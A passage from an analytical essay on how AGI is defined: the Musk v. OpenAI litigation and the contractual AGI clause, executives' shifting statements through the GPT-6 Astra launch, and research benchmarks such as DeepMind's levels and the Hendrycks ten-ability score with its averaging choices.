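OpenAI responded within a week with its *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), which asked for a judge who specialised in complicated cases and denied that any Founding Agreement existed. The application said that the documents Musk relied on, a certificate of incorporation and a few emails, contained no promises to him. It also said that Musk was a competitor who would use the case to seek access to OpenAI's records and technology.

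OpenAI's only statement on whether its technology was AGI was the bracketed phrase "when it does not", placed after a quotation of Musk's definition. It offered no definition of its own and did not need one at that stage. A detailed answer could have weakened its position with Microsoft, as could the research paper on levels of AI that it held back.

Later that month OpenAI filed a demurrer, an objection that a claim would fail even if every fact in it were true. Local News Matters reported that the company also asked the court to strike out the requests for rulings on AGI. OpenAI argued that courts decide actual disputes, and that Musk wanted a ruling on Q* although he "does not even know what Q* is". Musk replied that if a court could not review a system in development, OpenAI could keep it in development indefinitely. A court can hardly assess an unfinished system, as OpenAI argued, but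 the developer decides when to call it finished. OpenAI's argument was weaker for GPT-4, which had been on sale for a year.

OpenAI did describe AGI in April 2025, in counterclaims it filed in a second case that Musk had brought. OpenAI (2025) first called AGI artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". A few pages later, it wrote of systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. Neither passage requires the system to be "highly autonomous", as the charter does. OpenAI also called GPT-4 a breakthrough "on the path to AGI", which implies that GPT-4 was not yet AGI.

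### A verdict about dates

Musk withdrew the first case before the court had ruled on OpenAI's objections, and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024. The second case focused more on OpenAI's legal duties as a charity. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject Musk's claims without a trial. The claims then in dispute included fraud and breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is a legal duty to use money or property for the charitable purpose it was given for.

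The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. OpenAI announced its new terms with Microsoft the same day. Under those terms, even a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have had little effect on payments between the two companies.

Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes a trial about donations and control. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had moved the nonprofit's staff and technology into a business that enriched them. The defendants argued that Musk's gifts were too general to create a charitable trust, and that OpenAI had spent them long before the three-year time limit for suing ran out. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone.

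On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Gold and Delouya reported for CNN that the judge accepted the jury's findings as the court's own. She dismissed the claims the same day, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust.

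No court ruled on what AGI means or whether GPT-4 qualified. The claims were dismissed because they missed a three-year deadline, which suggests the case had moved far from those questions. GPT-4 was only 17 months old when Musk filed the federal suit, so a claim based on the model's abilities would almost certainly have been on time. The dismissed claims concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, which had begun years earlier.

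Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The July 2026 appeal to that court reported in MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) belongs to a separate case. Goldman notes that the judge expected Musk to have difficulty, because the date the time limit expired is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's factual findings. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) expect any appeal to focus on a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won on that point, the appeals court would have no finding about AGI to review.

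### How a judge would read the clause

If a court had to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI under the contract with Microsoft, it would start with the contract's wording. Under California's Civil Code, for example, judges give words their ordinary and popular meaning unless the parties used them in a technical sense or gave them a special meaning. "AGI" has no settled ordinary meaning, so the contract's own definition would matter most. Musk's phrase about "a wide variety of tasks" would matter little, because it came from his complaint, not the contract.

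GPT-4 would probably not have met the contract's definition. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, also quoted by Freethink, describes a large language model as a program that is "literally not doing anything until you type a prompt", which is hard to reconcile with the definition's words "highly autonomous". GPT-4 also could not do most paid work, whether measured by jobs, hours or wages. A judge could therefore have ruled against Musk without choosing between those measures or saying where AGI begins. With a much more capable system, such as GPT-6 Astra, a judge would find it harder to avoid choosing a measure.

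If the words allow more than one reading, the judge asks what the parties intended when they signed. California judges may consider outside evidence of this even when the words look clear, while courts in some other states are stricter about allowing it. The evidence could include drafts, emails and OpenAI's 2019 announcement, which refers to mastering fields "to the world-expert level". How the parties behaved afterwards also counts. OpenAI and Microsoft both treated GPT-4 as licensed technology, and Microsoft built products on it. A court has little reason to prefer an outsider's reading of a contract when both parties agree on what it covers.

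Musk was also relying on the definition on OpenAI's website, because the contract was still private. That definition may not have been the whole test, since the companies had reportedly added a profit standard in 2023. His alleged agreement with OpenAI did not clarify the test either. The certificate of incorporation mentions "artificial intelligence" but not AGI, and the email he relied on referred only to creating "the first general AI".

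Both sides would call expert witnesses. An expert could tell the court what AI researchers meant by AGI in 2019, or run tests on GPT-4 and explain the results. The judge would decide whether the expert's methods were sound enough to admit the testimony, and whether the contract required the abilities that the tests measured. Musk's experts would presumably have cited the "Sparks" paper. OpenAI's could have cited a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind that, according to Freethink, placed ChatGPT and similar models at the lowest of five levels. But DeepMind called that level "Emerging AGI", so Musk could have cited it too.

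Musk's biggest obstacle was that the contract named a decision-maker. When a contract leaves a decision to one party or a third person, courts usually ask whether that person decided honestly and within the contract's terms, and sometimes whether the decision was reasonable, rather than deciding the matter themselves. They tend to defer more to a neutral expert than to someone with a stake in the result, so the independent panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in October 2025 would have been harder to challenge than OpenAI's board.

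Northlight, the invented developer whose board decides when it has reached AGI, illustrates when a court might step in. If the directors study the test results, hear from experts and vote that the system is not AGI, a judge will probably let the decision stand, even if many researchers disagree. If they vote without looking at any evidence, the judge may tell them to consider the question properly. If emails show that they kept AGI off the agenda as a favour to the licensee, the judge may treat the board's silence as bad faith and decide the question for it. Musk needed to prove something like this last example, so he devoted much of his complaint to how OpenAI had chosen its directors.

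### Courts as deciders

Unlike OpenAI's board or Microsoft, a judge has no financial interest in the result and normally gives reasons, which a higher court can review. A court can also order a company to hand over evidence, so expert witnesses might have been able to see the training data that Marcus could not, under an order to keep it confidential. Catherine Flick, an ethics professor, said that American courts have produced "all sorts of ridiculous definitions" and that a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would convince almost nobody. Such a ruling could still settle who owns a licence, even if it did not persuade scientists.

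Courts are slow, and they act only when someone sues. More than three years passed between GPT-4's release and the verdict, and by then OpenAI had released several newer models. Microsoft and OpenAI had the clearest right to ask a court what their contract meant, but they renegotiated it instead. Microsoft was not a defendant in Musk's first case, so a ruling that it had no right to GPT-4 might not have bound it. Most people have no contract to enforce. Brian Quinn, a law professor at Boston College, told reporters in 2024 that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring a claim, because he was no longer a director. Quinn would have taken the same suit much more seriously from an official of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated.

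Judges are also confined to the texts and claims before them. During the trial, each side accused the other of neglecting AI safety, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from presenting evidence about it and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions on the subject. She was right, because the case was about charitable trust. Under the same limits, a court interpreting a licence would not consider whether the system was dangerous. Its reading of one contract also would not settle what AGI means in another contract or a law.

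Another difficulty is that Musk owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. Besides the ruling on GPT-4, he asked the court to make OpenAI publish its research and technology, which xAI could then have used. He could therefore have gained from winning even though he promised to give any damages to charity. Gonzalez Rogers, speaking without the jury present, called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field. In September 2026 his AI company, by then called SpaceXAI, was still pursuing a competition-law case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

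A self-interested rival can still be right, and rivals are among the few who have both the money to sue and the knowledge to spot a dubious claim. But their interest makes it harder for a court to demand evidence, because the confidential records that would help a judge decide whether a model is AGI would also help a competitor build one. A public official would not have that conflict. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent nearly a year negotiating OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Murray and Andhov cite Musk's defeat as an example of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its purpose.

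## What company leaders say AGI is

No court has ruled on what AGI means, and OpenAI's board has had little reason to do so since April 2026. Most public claims about whether AGI has arrived therefore come from executives, in essays, interviews and product launches. These claims don't change anyone's legal rights, but investors, customers and job applicants act on them. Critics often say executives define AGI in whatever way suits their company's commercial interests at the time. The OpenAI–Microsoft contract allows a rough test of that explanation, because it gave those two companies, but not the others, a stake in the definition until a known date.

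### Definitions and evasions, 2023 to July 2026

In February 2023, Sam Altman described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans" in an OpenAI essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI's charter had defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most paid work. Altman's description includes neither condition, and OpenAI has used both definitions since.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made general intelligence the company's goal in January 2024 without defining it. He told The Verge that he had no one-sentence definition and that what mattered was breadth of ability. He said he announced the goal partly because the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems. In July 2025 he changed the goal to "personal superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work.

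In March 2024, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he expected AGI within five years if it meant software that did slightly better than most people on a chosen set of tests, such as a bar exam. GPT-4 had scored well on the bar exam a year earlier, so his prediction depended heavily on who chose the other tests.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, rejected the term AGI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling it imprecise and loaded with associations from science fiction. He preferred "powerful AI", by which he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer as a remote employee does and to work alone for days or weeks on one task. It would also run as millions of copies. His definition is more exact than anything Altman or Zuckerberg had offered, though the number of copies depends on the supply of chips as much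 as on the system's ability. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026.

In January 2025, Altman wrote in his essay *Reflections* that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but in an interview with Bloomberg he called AGI "a very sloppy term". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes his explanation that some people would call each of OpenAI's five levels of progress AGI. The Marketing AI Institute observed that the two statements left people unsure how OpenAI defined what it was confident of building.

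A month later, in *Three Observations*, Altman described AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. He said in a footnote that OpenAI did not mean to alter or interpret the definitions in its agreement with Microsoft.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft set a very different standard that February. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent a year. At that rate output doubles in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent, which is closer to the usual rate. No developer could meet this standard just by releasing a model, however good, because businesses would first have to reorganise around it.

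According to *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities and perform consistently. A system that is brilliant at one task and helpless at a similar one would not qualify. He has also proposed a thought experiment of training a system only on what people knew in 1910 to see whether it arrives at general relativity. Most people would fail this test, so it compares AI with the best human minds.

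By the summer of 2025, several prominent people had become less enthusiastic about the term. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term", and that the investor Andrew Ng and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, both thought it was overhyped. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but a few months later he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

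Late that year Altman suggested that AGI might already have arrived without anyone noticing. "We never defined that," he said on the Big Technology Podcast, as Windows Central reported. OpenAI had published a definition in 2018 and signed a contract that contained one, so he was wrong if he was speaking for the company. In another interview, covered in Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI*, he said he had several definitions and cared more about whether AI could make new discoveries.

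In 2026 Altman reportedly dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also told CNBC that it was close enough to be a problem in contracts. On a podcast that July, he said that AGI was very near and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was approaching the threshold, according to 龙's summary in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, just over four months after its payments to Microsoft stopped depending on AGI. The company trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, in its largest training run to date. In *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) describes a demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. Astra uses browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a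 person does. This ability matters for the charter's definition because much paid work consists of operating software, and a system that can only write answers needs someone to act on them.

Thompson (2026) interviewed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, before the announcement, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. According to 卜's Chinese account of the interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, Brockman thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, and that in some sense the AGI era had already begun.

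He was just as imprecise at the press briefing. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model." He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then added, "I think we're there." He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

Someone then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack of what followed. Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

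Reporters who covered the launch of GPT-6 Astra gave different accounts of whether OpenAI had claimed to reach AGI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported that Brockman considered Astra to be AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that OpenAI itself said Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI. Bauschard wrote that OpenAI had not officially declared anything. Constantin and Franzen also gave different definitions of AGI. Constantin wrote that OpenAI defines it as systems generally smarter than humans, while Franzen gave the definition in OpenAI's charter.

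Brockman's recorded words indicate that there was no determination under the contract that Astra was AGI. He stated a personal belief, named no test that Astra had passed and mentioned no board vote. When a reporter offered him the chance to make a formal declaration, he explained why one was no longer needed.

OpenAI formally classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity under its preparedness framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI had slowed the release for more safety tests once it saw that Astra might reach this level, and it limited the strongest abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI wrote the definition and applied it to its own product, so the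 finding was no more independent than a claim of AGI would have been. But unlike the phrase "the AGI era", which committed OpenAI to nothing, the finding identified a particular ability and changed what the company did.

Huang also posted on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, notes that he pointed to the 100,000 Nvidia GPUs behind Astra and another 400,000 on the way. It was his second such claim of the year. In March, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he had cited the success of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, but not Nvidia.

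Nvidia's CEO called the AGI debate "kind of senseless" on an investor call on 26 August, and said that what counted was whether AI did useful, profitable work. The call fell between his two claims, eleven days before his post. PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Is Already Productive, Not Just Promising* (2026) adds that Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

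### What commercial interest predicts

If leaders define AGI to suit their companies, the end of the AGI clause on 27 April 2026 should have changed what leaders at OpenAI and Microsoft say about AGI, with little effect on what other leaders say.

| Company | What its interest favoured before 27 April 2026 | What its interest favours since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Promising that AGI is near, without saying anything that Microsoft could treat as a declaration | Claiming AGI whenever the claim helps to sell a model |
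| Microsoft | A standard so high that AGI stays far away | An easier standard, since it sells OpenAI's models and owns part of the company |
| Google DeepMind | A strict standard that rivals' models fail, at least until its own model leads | The same |
| Anthropic | A promise large enough to attract investors, in terms that set it apart from OpenAI | The same |
| Meta | An ambitious goal that attracts researchers, with no definition that could show Meta to be behind | The same |
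| Nvidia | Anything that implies its customers need more chips | The same |

The first prediction for OpenAI is the least certain, because the company had reasons both to declare AGI and to hold back, and a theory that fits either outcome explains little. Two of OpenAI's actions in 2025 show that it chose caution. Altman added a disclaimer about Microsoft to a general essay on AI, and OpenAI withheld its research paper on levels of AI while it was negotiating. Only the commercial explanation fits the disclaimer, because Altman would have had no reason to mention a contract if he merely thought the word was vague or the systems were not yet good enough.

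Brockman said in September that the term no longer triggered anything. He may have been explaining why OpenAI had nothing left to declare, since "declaring AGI" had for seven years meant taking a step under the Microsoft contract. The remark can also be read as an admission that OpenAI was finally free to talk about AGI, but it is weaker evidence of that than it looks.

Nadella's standard is what the theory predicts for Microsoft in early 2025, when the company could have lost income and perhaps access to new models if AGI was found to have been reached. This doesn't prove the theory, because people with no such stake have proposed similar standards. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI, for example, is also based on economic effects rather than on the machine itself. A better test would be whether Nadella accepts an easier standard than 10 percent growth now that Microsoft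 would no longer lose by a finding of AGI. If he doesn't, he probably meant it all along.

The theory would fit anything Huang said about AGI, because each of his positions helps Nvidia sell chips. His claims in March and September made its chips look like the route to AGI, and with his dismissal in August he implied to investors that the chips were profitable whether or not AGI came. His record is more useful as a comparison. He declared AGI both before and after the clause ended, as one would expect of someone it did not affect.

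Zuckerberg's remark about researchers is direct evidence of a commercial motive for talking about general intelligence, since he stated the motive himself. It explains his choice of name for the goal better than it explains what he meant by the name. Amodei's preference for a different term may have been commercial or a matter of principle. A separate term helps Anthropic stand apart from OpenAI, but many academics share his complaint that AGI is imprecise, and a company that only wanted investors' attention might have done better to use the famous term.

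### Three other explanations

AI systems improved greatly over these years, and people might call them AGI more often for that reason alone. The best evidence for this comes from the months after April 2026. If only the contract had held OpenAI back, its leaders could have claimed AGI in May, but in July Altman still said GPT-5.6 fell short of the threshold. By September Amazon had also paid its full investment, so no known payment to OpenAI depended on whether it had reached AGI. OpenAI presumably wanted customers, staff and investors as much in July as in September, and the obvious difference between those months was Astra.

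This does not rule out a commercial motive, because a claim of AGI attracts the most attention at a launch. Altman had also suggested in late 2025, before the contract changed, that AGI might already have slipped past. The clause was still in force, but by then an outside panel had to confirm any declaration before the payments stopped, so casual remarks carried less risk. The most likely explanation for the September claim is that the new model made it plausible and OpenAI could make it safely under the new contract.

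When people disagree about whether the same system is AGI, the better explanation is that the term has long had various meanings, since improvements in AI cannot account for the disagreement. The clearest case is inside Google. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI began with the first large language models, because those models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Hassabis, who works for the same parent company, sets a standard that those models fall far short of. Google's commercial interest is unlikely to require both positions.

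Musser explains that generality and level of intelligence are separate, because a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but clumsy. In the same article, Agüera y Arcas says that many people now use AGI to mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. Someone who uses AGI to mean breadth alone can therefore say it arrived years ago, while someone who also requires the level of a great scientist can say it hasn't arrived yet, even if they agree about what every model can do.

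Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, tried Astra and was doubtful. He told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Under the charter's definition, though, doing a skilled person's work faster is one way to outperform that person, and the charter does not mention creativity.

The turn against the term "AGI" in mid-2025 has more than one possible explanation. Altman voiced his doubts about the term while OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft over its place in their contract, which suggests a commercial motive. But Schmidt, Ng and Sacks, who were not parties to the contract, turned against the term in the same period. They may have had their own interests, or they may have tired of a term that people used in different ways.

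Some apparent contradictions disappear when the statements are read in context. On the August call, Huang was telling investors whether AGI was a sensible goal, and even then he said it had arrived for certain tasks. In September he was welcoming a customer's new product. Nadella was talking about when AI would have changed the economy, and he could still think a particular model was very clever. Altman could believe that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and still find the term sloppy, because it is possible to know how to build something without having a precise definition of it.

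Brockman gave several answers in one briefing. He said Astra might be the one, but left it to the reader to decide whether it qualified before giving his own view. When asked about a formal declaration, he talked about the old contract. To compare what leaders believe, an interviewer would have to ask each of them the same question, with a definition and a test attached. Huang came closest to answering such a question in 2024, when he described the kind of tests he had in mind, but he left the choice of tests to someone else.

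## Definitions written by researchers

Researchers have tried harder than executives to say what AGI means and how to test for it, so an interviewer who wanted to ask every company leader the same question could borrow a definition from them. Google DeepMind published one proposal in 2023 and another in 2026, and Hendrycks and colleagues published theirs in 2025. All three cite François Chollet's earlier definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

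### DeepMind's levels

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. They argued that a definition should describe what a system can do, not how it does it or whether it is conscious. It should measure both how well the system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. It should cover mental tasks, including learning new skills, without requiring a robot body. Being able to do a task should be enough, even if nobody has deployed the system. Tests should resemble tasks people value in real life, and the definition should mark stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

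The resulting grid separates narrow systems from general ones on one axis and ranks performance on the other, with five levels above a level zero for tools that involve no AI.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | None |
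| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues thought that Level 2 fitted many existing ideas of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to Level 4. OpenAI could therefore build a system that many researchers would call AGI but that falls about two levels short of its own definition.

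The word "most" is as ambiguous here as it was in the charter. Suppose a system takes 100 tests and performs at the 99th percentile on 60 of them and at the 40th on the rest. If "most" means more than half, the system is a Virtuoso AGI. If it means 90 out of 100, the system is only an Emerging AGI, three levels lower, because it reaches even the 50th percentile on just 60 tests. Morris and colleagues expected the right proportion to be very high but below 100 percent, and they left the exact figure to later research.

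"Levels of AGI" does not propose a set of tests, partly because it argues that people from other organisations and disciplines should help to design one. It calls for a "living benchmark", to which testers would keep adding tasks. This would make it harder for developers to train for the test, but somebody would have to decide which new tasks were fair.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of DeepMind's competitor Anthropic, liked the grid. In *Import AI 348*, Clark (2023) suggested that the next time people tried to define AGI in policy, "we can just point people to this", since human performance is measurable. That was too hopeful, because a percentile can be measured only after somebody has chosen the tasks and the people to compare against, and the grid specifies neither in enough detail for a law.

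According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the grid allows a system to be only narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task it masters. This would help classify a system that can do all the work of an accounting firm and nothing else, which is much less narrow than AlphaGo. It would also create more boundaries that the parties to a contract could dispute.

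The grid's eight authors all worked at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" two decades earlier. Google in effect both employed them and funded the work. There is little sign that they tilted the grid in Google's favour, since they put its chatbot Bard on the same level as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### A score out of 100

According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the vague "wide range" of tasks in DeepMind's grid with a list. They define AGI as a system that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

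Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by a system's score on ten broad abilities, each weighted at 10 percent and divided into smaller skills. A system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many kinds of mental tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. Tests whose scores do so probably draw on a common ability.

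| Ability, each worth 10 percent | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
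| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it learns from new experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
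| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each skill within an ability is weighted separately. Of the ten points for reasoning, four are for induction, or working out a hidden rule from examples. Deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth two points each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. The test for adaptation is a card-sorting exercise in which the test-taker is told only "right" or "wrong" and must infer the rule. GPT-5 received full marks for deduction, understanding beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of seven.

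Long-term memory storage was the largest gap. Tests of it include asking a system to recall a conversation from the day before, or to keep applying a correction without a reminder. Developers often work around the weakness by giving a model a very long text at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it uses working memory to hide a lack of lasting memory, and they doubt it can support work lasting weeks.

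Graders score models by hand. The paper describes tasks and gives examples but sets no fixed questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. They should also reword questions, in case a developer has trained its model on similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may score differently and leave readers to judge which scores are reasonable. This is sensible in research, but under a contract each side could hire its own grader.

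The 100 percent mark is also stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. In the paper, it represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not someone with a college degree. Most graduates would presumably lose points somewhere, perhaps on calculus or musical judgement, and so fall short of the level of intelligence that the definition attributes to them. Aguilera Briones praises the method for its tested measures and clear comparison group, but notes that the definition does not settle whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it. The charter does settle this, by specifying "highly autonomous systems".

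As of August 2026, the project's website listed scores from Hendrycks and colleagues for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but for no later model. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by one of the 33 authors, gave a 50 percent chance that a public model would score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough. In a later note on the article, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in those dates.

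### How the average decides the answer

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten marks, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean of the percentage scores for the ten abilities. They could instead have used the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of those percentages. The two methods give the same result when a system is equally good at everything and diverge when it has a serious weakness.

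| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 100 percent, one at 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Nine at 100 percent, one at 1 | 90.1 | 63 |
| Nine at 100 percent, one at 10 | 91 | 79 |
| Nine at 100 percent, one at 50 | 95 | 93 |
| All ten at 80 percent | 80 | 80 |

Suppose Northlight and Harbour, the invented developer and its licensee, agree that AGI means a score of 85 percent. Northlight builds a system with perfect marks for everything except long-term memory storage, where it scores zero. If the overall score is an arithmetic mean, Northlight has built AGI and Harbour loses its right to later models. If it is a geometric mean, the system scores zero and the licence continues. The companies can agree on every test result and still need a court to decide which mean the contract requires.

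Weights can have the same effect. If memory storage were worth 28 percent and the other nine abilities 8 percent each, the same system would score 72 by the arithmetic mean and fail. A company that knew its system's weakness could protect itself by negotiating the weights in an appendix that few outsiders would read.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean overstates progress because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati, who works at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, points out that human abilities depend on each other and that the weakest part often limits a complex system. He replaces the single average with a family of them:

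M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, and p sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which penalizes low scores more, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes them more again. Fourati calculates the result for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4's score falls from 27 percent to 7 percent, and GPT-5's falls from 58 percent, the total he started with, to 24 percent.

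The objection is sound, but the new numbers are less reliable than they look because they depend on Fourati's choices. Any zero score makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent instead of zero. A floor of 1 percent, still a very poor mark, would raise it to about 39 percent. Northlight's forgetful system would have a geometric mean of 25 percent with Fourati's floor and would score about 38 percent on his combined measure. The range of p is also a choice. Fourati adds that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on a separate reasoning test, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily agree by chance.

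His method is also very sensitive to small differences near zero. In the table above, raising one ability from 0 to 1 percent adds a tenth of a point to the arithmetic mean and 63 points to the geometric mean. If the test is graded by hand, that difference may depend on whether the grader gives credit for one half-remembered answer.

In their own paper, Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of the criticism. They write that the total score "could be misleading", and that a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Khoja and Hiscott likewise write that a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link".

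The definition itself also avoids the problem because it requires 100 percent, which a system can reach by either mean only with full marks in every ability. No ability can earn more than ten points, so superhuman mathematics can't make up for poor hearing. The choice of average matters when the threshold is lower, as in Khoja's forecast. A threshold of 95 percent guarantees at least half marks in every ability, because a system can lose only five points, but a system can score 90 percent while lacking one ability entirely.

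### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's newer proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten mental faculties but has no overall score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

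Testing has three stages. Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that have never been public. They then give a large sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty and plot the results as a profile. A system that falls behind on even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asks for similar consistency from AGI.

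Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind criticise earlier tests, including the 2025 one by Hendrycks and his co-authors, for covering too little of human thought and lacking solid comparisons with people. But changing the list of abilities also changes how much each one counts. Speed makes up a tenth of the 2025 score, whereas DeepMind does not count it as a faculty and recommends measuring it separately. Leaving speed out would raise GPT-5's 2025 score from 57 to 60 percent. Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, but the only skill devoted to it in the 2025 list, understanding other people's beliefs, is worth 2 percent of the score.

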